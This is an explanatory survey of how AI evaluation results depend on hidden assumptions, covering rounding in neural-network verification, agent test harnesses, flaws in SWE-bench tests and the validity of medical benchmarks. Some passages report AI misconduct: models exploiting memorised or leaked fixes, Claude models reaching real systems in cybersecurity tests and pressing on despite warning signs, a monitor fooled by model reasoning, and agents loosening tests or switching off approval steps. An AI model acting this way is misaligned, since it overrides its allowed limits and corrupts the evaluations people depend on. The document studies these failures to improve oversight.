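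The misses on precision are the most troubling, because developers often deploy a network in a different number format from the verifier's. The last column is easier to dispute, because the hard network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. The verifiers therefore missed behavior that was possible but that nobody had observed. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. They also attribute the successes on the medium network to luck, since their theory gives these verifiers no guarantee.

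They do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect any such tool to need strong assumptions about the environment. Jia and Rinard had already asked developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

One way round the problem is to use integers, because integer addition gives the same answer in any order as long as the numbers stay within range. Many developers already convert networks to 8-bit integers to save memory and time, but these networks need different verification methods because the leading verifiers work with real numbers. Another option is to force every machine to produce identical floating-point results, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this slows computation and takes engineering effort. *TAO* instead accepts a result if each operation stays within a tolerance. This checks whether a computation was carried out properly, not whether the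 network is robust across a region.

### Verifying the code itself

Software engineers have tools that analyse C programs with their actual floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of these tools on neural-network code. One of their examples is SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to a neuron's output:

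SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In real arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The error comes from the addition in the denominator. Single-precision numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just above 15, so the computer rounds 16.00000286 up to about 16.00000381. This makes the denominator slightly too large and the result slightly too small. A proof that relied on SoftSign never falling would be wrong about this program, although a difference this small may not affect the network's final answer.

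Manino and colleagues assembled 912 programs with known verdicts, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They gave each tool 15 minutes per program. On average, the tools answered 11 per cent correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The average tool solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers, but 3 per cent of those about networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft. Verifiers that assume real arithmetic can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

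Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the problems but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

This approach deals with the order of addition by analysing one program, in which the order is fixed. The result applies only if that program is deployed. Manino and colleagues generated their C code with tools meant for microcontrollers, so their results do not apply to the same network running on a graphics processor. They also had to assume how C's mathematical library rounds functions such as the exponential, and this rounding differs between implementations.

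Translation to C also exposed false alarms. For two competition properties, verifiers had reported inputs that broke the property, but none did so in the C version. Ignoring rounding can therefore make a network look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

### Certificates with an allowance for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, keeps the proof in real arithmetic and adds an allowance for rounding. The method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Let m(x) be the margin, the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival, and let ε now be the maximum straight-line distance from x. In real arithmetic, the margin can fall by at most Lε within that distance, so the predicted label cannot change if m(x) > Lε for every rival.

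The deployed network has no such constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore bounds the rounding error separately. Write m̂ for the margin that the computer actually produces, E₀ for the largest possible rounding error in the margin at the reference input and E₁ for the largest anywhere in the region. For any nearby input x′,

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − Lε − E₁

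If the last expression is positive for every rival, the computed label cannot change.

The error bounds rest on a classical result about sums of products. Apart from a tiny term for numbers very close to zero, the computed sum of n products differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double. This holds for every order of addition, so the certifier does not have to search for the worst one. The price is a looser bound. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, with ordinary rounding to the nearest number, the formula places the computed answer within about 6 of the exact answer, 1. That range includes both 0 and 1.

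Murray first checked whether the allowance was necessary, using an earlier certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers and found none for any test image at the usual ε. False certificates existed for specially chosen images, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the networks' weights to magnify rounding. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals, but the earlier certifier issued at least 24, 204 and 370 false certificates for ordinary test images. The new certifier rejected all of them.

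These results suggest that rounding poses little danger to a normally trained network with comfortable margins, at least in single precision. Rounding matters more when the network comes from an untrusted supplier or the proof only just succeeded.

The allowance prevents some correct certificates from being issued. The next table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify in single precision. The last column gives the percentage when measurements from a double-precision run of the same network are used to tighten the error bounds before deployment.

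| Dataset | Real arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

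The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses little, so network size does not explain the heavy loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers involved, and CIFAR-10's inputs are much larger relative to ε.

Murray's method takes a few thousandths of a second to certify an input on a laptop, and it has certified networks with up to 12 hidden layers and others up to 1,024 neurons wide. Lipschitz methods that ignore rounding have scaled to networks with billions of parameters. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, also accounts for rounding, but its single-precision analysis certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers Murray tried. In half precision (16 bits), Murray's method certified nothing, which is a serious limitation because specialised AI hardware often uses 16 bits or fewer.

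Murray states the assumptions about execution in detail. The computer must round each operation to the nearest representable number, and the network may use only activation functions that add no rounding, such as ReLU. The theory does not cover merged operations or hardware-specific routines. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant only for sums that run in sequence, and relied on the textbook result for other orders. The certifier is an unverified Python program.

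In the experiments, Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor and avoided TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because it replaces the very smallest numbers with zero. An extension of the theory allows for that replacement but has no machine-checked proof. A certificate obtained in Murray's set-up does not cover the same network deployed on a graphics processor with merged layers.

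## One benchmark, many scores: choices made in the test software

A benchmark score, like a robustness certificate, applies to one way of running a model. Testing a language model involves many choices outside the network, including how to word the questions, which settings to use, how to connect the tools, how to access the model and which answers to count as correct. These choices are part of the test harness, and scores are seldom published with a full description of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, goes through the choices in order in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025).

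### From the prompt to the provider

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI compared four popular programs that run these same questions and found that each gave the model different instructions. Two of them included an instruction to think step by step, and two did not. The default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, was 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

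Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with several prompts and temperatures, and the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. That difference of about 12 questions was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the same set-up. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports the range as an effect of configuration and does not mention that it was not significant. For recent models on a plain multiple-choice test, the wording of the prompt probably matters little.

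The harness matters much more when the model works as an agent. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix bugs in real software. It works through a scaffold, the part of the harness that runs the agent and gives it tools for tasks such as searching and editing files. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Scaffolds built by different companies differ in many ways at once, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built three of their own for *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. (They use "harness" for roughly what Epoch AI calls a scaffold.) They tested three models with each scaffold on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal version had no retries or checks. The improved version condensed the material shown to the model and retried failed tool calls. The full version also made the model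 check each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Each model ranks first under one harness. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals of order among nine possible comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. They also chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately chose dissimilar harnesses, so the experiment was likely to show a large harness effect and a small model effect. They do not claim that the ratio between the two holds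 generally. Even so, the results show that a gap of a few points between two models means little if their developers used different harnesses.

The execution environment, the virtual machine or container in which the agent works, can also affect the score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical problems. If a model solves 70 per cent of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent. A worse fault helped the IQuest-Coder model beat much larger models. According to The Decoder, its test environment still contained each project's full history, including later changes, and the model looked up the fixes there.

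Scoring also requires software. For GPQA Diamond, a short program extracts the chosen letter from the answer. Other benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers or to play a customer the agent must serve. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents' success rates changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. It also cites a review of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline-booking tasks.

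Finally, the score depends on which company serves the model. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI tested them with the same questions and settings. According to The Decoder's description of Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scores around 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond with the best of 15 providers and below 40 per cent with the worst. Some providers refused requests when they were busy, returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so the spread reflects the reliability of the service as well as the model's answers. It normally resolves such errors before publishing scores on its own website.

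Other faults produce no error message. One provider never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. An evaluator who tested only one level would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

### Repairs that the tests wrongly reject

Even with a perfect harness around the agent, the score depends on what the grader accepts. Each SWE-bench Verified task comes from a resolved bug report, or issue, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. After the model changes the code, the grader runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes on the old code and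 should still pass if the change has broken nothing else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own repair. The benchmark uses them as a specification for every possible repair, so it may reject correct repairs or accept faulty ones.

OpenAI checked whether the tests were rejecting correct solutions. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In 2026 it audited 138 of those 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

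In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail of the original repair. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to read type annotations when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that was missing from the description. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.

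The 82 tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If none of them is solvable from the description alone, a model that has not seen the answers cannot score above 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. OpenAI found that models were getting some of these tasks right from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some original repairs or task descriptions word for word. The benchmark depended on models not already knowing the answers, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

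### Repairs that the tests wrongly accept

OpenAI chose its sample from tasks that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but finding tests that are too loose requires checking repairs that passed.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the grader runs only the test files the developers changed in the original repair. They ran all of each project's tests on repairs from three coding tools. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to write more tests, partly by inventing plausible but wrong repairs and looking for tests that would catch them. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, searched for any input on which a repair by Claude Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the developers' repair.

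| | Repairs examined | Standard applied | Passing repairs rejected | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three tools | All the project's own tests | 7.8% | 4.5 points on average |
| Yu and colleagues | Top 30 agents | Additional tests | 19.8% | 14.6 points on average |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same behaviour as the developers' repair | 31.5% | 26.8 points |

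The last rejection rate is calculated from the scores that Ma and colleagues report, 85.0 per cent before the audit and 58.2 per cent after it. With 500 tasks, these scores correspond to 425 and 291 passing repairs, so the audit overturned 134 of the 425. Ma and colleagues describe 26.8 per cent as the share of passing repairs that the audit overturned, but 134 is 26.8 per cent of all 500 tasks.

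Both the systems and the standards differ, and the strictest standard is open to dispute because a repair can behave differently from the developers' version and still be correct. Wang and colleagues also searched for such differences and found them in 29.6 per cent of passing repairs. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged only 28.6 per cent certainly wrong. They estimate that weak tests of both kinds raised scores by about 6 points. A score of 58.2 per cent for Claude is probably too low.

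The additional tests had the same weakness as the originals. Yu and colleagues read through all 500 tasks, found 53 in which their new tests required details of the developers' repair, and corrected those tests. Leaving these tasks out lowers the number of rejected repairs from 2,184 to 1,683 of 11,041, or 15.2 per cent. With the corrected tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it to fifth place.

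In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, it is hard to tell whether the repairs or the new test is at fault. The task is to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The original tests try only a password made of text. Twenty-five repairs passed these tests but failed when Yu and colleagues supplied a number, because, unlike the developers' repair, they do not convert the password to text. That is a fault only if Django should accept a number as a password, which the task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not specify. A critic could therefore say that the new test checks behaviour nobody asked for.

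When Ma and colleagues gave Claude a formal specification of the required behaviour, its average score on the original tests rose from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from the hidden tests and the developers' repair, which the program that generated the specifications could access. When Claude had to write a specification first, its score did not improve. In a separate audit, only 56 per cent of the specifications it wrote were acceptable, and most of the rest left part of the required behaviour unconstrained. The key-value store example had the same kind of omission, since nobody had written that the store must keep whatever clients supply.

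Moving to a harder benchmark does not solve the problem. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit of its 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers marked 27.4 per cent of the tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1 per cent. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

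### A false statement about the test environment

In 2026, Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, the model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. The written instructions stated the assumption that the environment was a simulation without internet access. This was false, because a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left the internet available.

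Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the harness and to operating errors. The models had been told something false, and their written reasoning suggested that they believed it. In September, after finding a fourth incident and investigating further, Anthropic revised this conclusion and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to complete the task.

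Part of the evidence came from replaying the test of Claude Mythos 5 with altered information. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false instruction therefore does not fully explain what happened, although Anthropic also believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for such tests. Evaluators should verify the isolation before every test, confirm that the task is solvable and state which systems the model may touch. They should also write "You should not access the internet", which in Jackson and Zave's terms is a requirement on the model's behaviour, instead of "You do not have internet access", which is an environment assumption. The requirement still applies if someone misconfigures a machine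 and makes the assumption false.

Anthropic also recommends monitoring during the test, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the model. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### A record of the harness with every score

Several researchers propose that developers publish a description of the harness with each score. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the software around an agent into eight components.

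| Component | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides up a task and when it stops |
| Context and memory | What the model sees and what it keeps from earlier steps |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions are available |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures |
| Sandboxing | Limits on access to files, networks and other programs |
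| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the agent's output, and logs |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Retries, time limits and saved states |

A single description of a harness would soon be out of date, because developers update it and some agents can edit their own tools and settings during a run. Gertler and colleagues therefore want a versioned record of the released configuration, the parts that may change, the configuration at the start of each run, any important changes during it, and the state at the end. They regard the harness as a kind of envelope, since it limits what the model's output can do. An agent can widen its own envelope by loosening a test, giving a tool more access and then switching off an approval step, although no single change may look serious.

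Such a record would have explained much of the variation between scaffolds. A reader comparing Zhang and colleagues' minimal and full versions would see that one of them checks its work and retries failed calls. The record would also help readers interpret a result that Gertler and colleagues cite, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 per cent on a mobile-app benchmark with one harness and 12 per cent with another. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task with the first harness and six with the second. The two runs may also have used different amounts of computing.

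It would have revealed less about the other problems in this section. The required fields identify the model but not the company serving it, so they would not explain why scores differ between providers. The definition of the harness excludes the code the agent works on, so the record need not mention solutions left in a project's history. It also does not cover the benchmark's hidden tests.

For the cybersecurity tests, the result would have depended on how someone filled in the sandboxing field. Copying the intended settings would have repeated the false statement that there was no internet access. Gertler and colleagues accept that a record can exist and still be unreliable. They want a recorder that the agent cannot alter, and they want the declared configuration compared with independent observations. Checking the network connection before the run would have exposed the fault with or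 without a published record.

Companies may object that a full record reveals designs they consider trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues reply that the public version can leave out source code and private prompts. The developer would keep the complete files and publish a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. An authorised auditor could then later confirm which version the developer used. Gertler and colleagues compare this with the component lists that software suppliers already provide for security.

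The amount of work depends on how much disclosure people expect. Software can generate most of a configuration record automatically, and the record could save outside evaluators some of the trial and error that Epoch AI describes in reproducing published scores. Measuring the effect of the harness takes more work. Zhang and colleagues' grid took 1,800 task attempts, and even their smallest recommended design, two models with two harnesses, doubles the work of an ordinary comparison. They also acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a developer from choosing the harness that makes its model look best.

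A developer can publish the tools, time limits and retry rules without giving away any answers, but deciding whether to publish the test content is harder. Epoch AI publishes its task definitions for several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, so others can check how it ran them. However, OpenAI found in an audit that models had learned published tasks and repairs, and it recommends password protection and privately written tests. Engineers had to read the hidden tests to find the `get_annotation` fault. If a benchmark's owner keeps its tests secret, the public has to rely on auditors with private access to find such faults.

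## From medical exam scores to patient care

A full record of the test harness would show a hospital how a language model got its score, but the hospital also needs to know whether the model will help its patients. The usual evidence comes from benchmarks such as MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The best models now score close to full marks on it. In an exam question, someone has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and put them into medical language.

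A high exam score is evidence about patient care only if several assumptions hold. The prompt must contain all the information the model needs. The person using the model must describe the problem well, understand the reply and act on it. Real cases must resemble the exam's cases. The scoring rule must also reflect how much harm each error does, and accuracy often does not. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. One model misses 40 emergencies and raises 10 false alarms, while another misses 10 and raises 40 false alarms. Both are 95 per cent accurate, but the first misses four times as many emergencies.

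This way of scoring is common. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 200 research papers on language, computer vision and medical imaging. Most of the frequently used metrics were fairly insensitive to the type of error, and few papers gave error bars. They distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which compares learning methods, from application-centric evaluation, which predicts what will happen when people use a model in a particular setting. Researchers mostly do learner-centric evaluation. Anyone who reads their results as application-centric makes unstated assumptions, such as that context does not matter and that all failures are equally bad.

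### A randomised study with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people use large language models (LLMs) for medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions the patient in each scenario might have.

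Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants each worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses. The conditions in a response counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

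When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

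| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the participant's answer, average (95% interval; control group 0.55–0.67) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

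Correct answers were lost when users gave incomplete information and when models made mistakes. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more later. In another example, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

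The second was the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Two cheaper tests did not predict these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time but had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

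The participants read about invented symptoms, without the fear or urgency of real illness, and the three models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether the people using them will benefit.

### Dividing the gap among assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, use this study to estimate how much each broken assumption matters. For a model f, they write R_B(f) for performance on the benchmark and R_D(f) for performance in deployment. The difference is approximately a sum of contributions, one for each assumption a:

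R_D(f) − R_B(f) ≈ Σₐ Γₐ

If performance means accuracy, Γₐ is negative when breaking the assumption makes results worse, and close to zero when the assumption holds.

Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the prompts and whether there is more than one message. Developers can test these by comparing benchmark conversations with a sample of real ones, and can often fix them by changing the benchmark. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, so testing them requires data about people's decisions or health. In one study that Raman and colleagues cite, health workers' opinions were a poor substitute for such data. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with a model's help, but they became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

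For naming a relevant condition in the public-user study, the steps are:

| What the accuracy measures | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a complete description by doctors | 95% | |
| Model's answer to a single message from a member of the public | 83% | −12 points |
| Model's answer over a whole conversation | 64% | −19 points |
| The person's own final answer | 34% | −30 points |

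Task assumptions account for 31 of the 61 points and outcome assumptions for the other 30. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap.

That conclusion depends on the order of the steps. In the last step, from the model's answers to people's answers, accuracy falls from 64 to 34 per cent, so people retain about 53 per cent of the model's successes. If they retained the same share when given the model's answers to the doctors' complete descriptions, relaxing the outcome assumption first would cut accuracy from 95 to about 50 per cent. That is a loss of 45 points, which leaves only 16 for the task assumptions. The total loss would still be 61 points, but the split between the outcome and task assumptions would be nearly three to one instead of even.

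The order matters because the losses overlap. If the model never mentions the right condition, the user cannot ignore it. Measuring each group of assumptions from the benchmark would give losses of 31 and 45 points, for a total of 76 instead of 61. Raman and colleagues accept that the sum is approximate and recommend using it only to rank assumptions for testing. They add that the total for task assumptions does not depend on the order, but this is true only if all the task assumptions come before the outcome assumptions.

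A broken assumption can also make a test too harsh. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies in scenarios written by clinicians. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes such failures partly to the test's format, especially the requirement to answer A, B, C or D. In its experiments, more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 points, which would be a positive Γ. The reply concludes only that researchers must also measure the effect of the format, not that natural conversation solves the problem.

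Raman and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form that records who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information, who makes the final decision and what outcome the score measures. They then propose evaluating a model in stages:

1. Compare the card with the intended use and list the differences.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of patients' own questions.
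3. Measure how much performance falls when these assumptions are relaxed, and improve the model where the fall is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance and by how much evidence already exists.
5. Test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

A small gap means only that the benchmark predicts performance in use. Raman and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that practitioners can safely deploy the model once the remaining gap is small enough. The three models chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent of cases on their own. If patients using the models achieved the same figure, the gap would be zero and nearly half of the decisions would still be wrong.

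Raman and colleagues argue that a few samples of real use are enough to test task assumptions, which answers critics who may think such testing costs too much. Tests of outcome assumptions need more people, but a study based on written scenarios can be fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, not counting the time of doctors and researchers. A trial with patients would cost far more. Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards lead to better decisions.

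### Stating the inference and its conditions

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before machine learning, since an intelligence test is also a set of questions whose score people use to draw wider conclusions. Their answer was validity theory, the study of what justifies an interpretation of a test score. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure, such as medical reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the theory to machine learning. They write M(F) for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions and I for the inference somebody wants to draw:

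M(F) ∧ A → I

This resembles Jackson and Zave's condition S ∧ A ⊨ R, except that a measurement replaces the specification and a conclusion replaces the requirement.

The method has four steps: define the inference, specify the conditions that would make it valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. An ambitious claim usually combines several smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. The table applies four of Freiesleben and Zezulka's inferences to a medical exam score.

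| Inference | What it would establish | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on new questions of the same kind | The questions are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other medical question sets | Performance is stable across datasets, and the score is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at diagnosis | The questions capture the essentials of diagnosis, the cases are representative and the metric reflects success |
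| Decision | A clinic should offer it to patients | The decision rule reflects benefits and harms, is fair across groups and has no bad effects on the wider system |

The evidence may support the first row but not the last. The public-user study undermines the inference about decisions for the three models it tested, but it gives no reason to think their exam scores were wrong.

Freiesleben and Zezulka show how to narrow a claim with the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. Across 160 entries, the best score for any outcome was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. But the data covered only 4,242 families and had 12,942 variables, so the models had little to learn from. Interviews with 40 of the families also turned up relevant facts that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong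 support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, which is a weaker claim than that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

The public-user study also supports only the narrow claim that, in autumn 2024, British adults using any of three chatbots did no better on ten written scenarios about common conditions than adults using their normal sources. It does not show that chatbots are useless to patients.

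Benchmark developers often skip the early steps of this method. Andrew Bean also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts coded 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 per cent drew their questions only from easily available data. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

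These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

The reviewers make eight recommendations:

- define what the benchmark measures
- measure nothing else
- choose representative questions
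- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for models that have seen the answers
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict performance on harder arithmetic. Medical exam questions also come from a test designed for people, and examiners can assume that a candidate knows how to interview a patient or will learn to.

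### Joining separate studies

A hospital will rarely find one study that covers every step from the benchmark to the patient, so it is more likely to combine several. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why this can fail even if every study is sound. In one hypothetical example, one study finds that a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the fabricated citations in memos from a research tool. Neither study tests whether the tool finds the right cases. If it misses a decisive case in 20 per cent of requests and the lawyers do not search for it themselves, a fifth of the final memos will be defective.

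The studies may fail to combine even when they cover the same systems and cases. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect and Z whether a defect remains after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

A study of reviewers usually estimates P(Z | D), averaged over all systems, but the equation uses P(Z | D, B). Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of defects on average, but high-scoring systems mostly leave things out while low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which are easier to spot. Reviewers will then catch fewer than 90 per cent of the defects from high-scoring systems. A hospital would make the same mistake if it assumed that doctors correct a strong model's errors as reliably as a weak one's.

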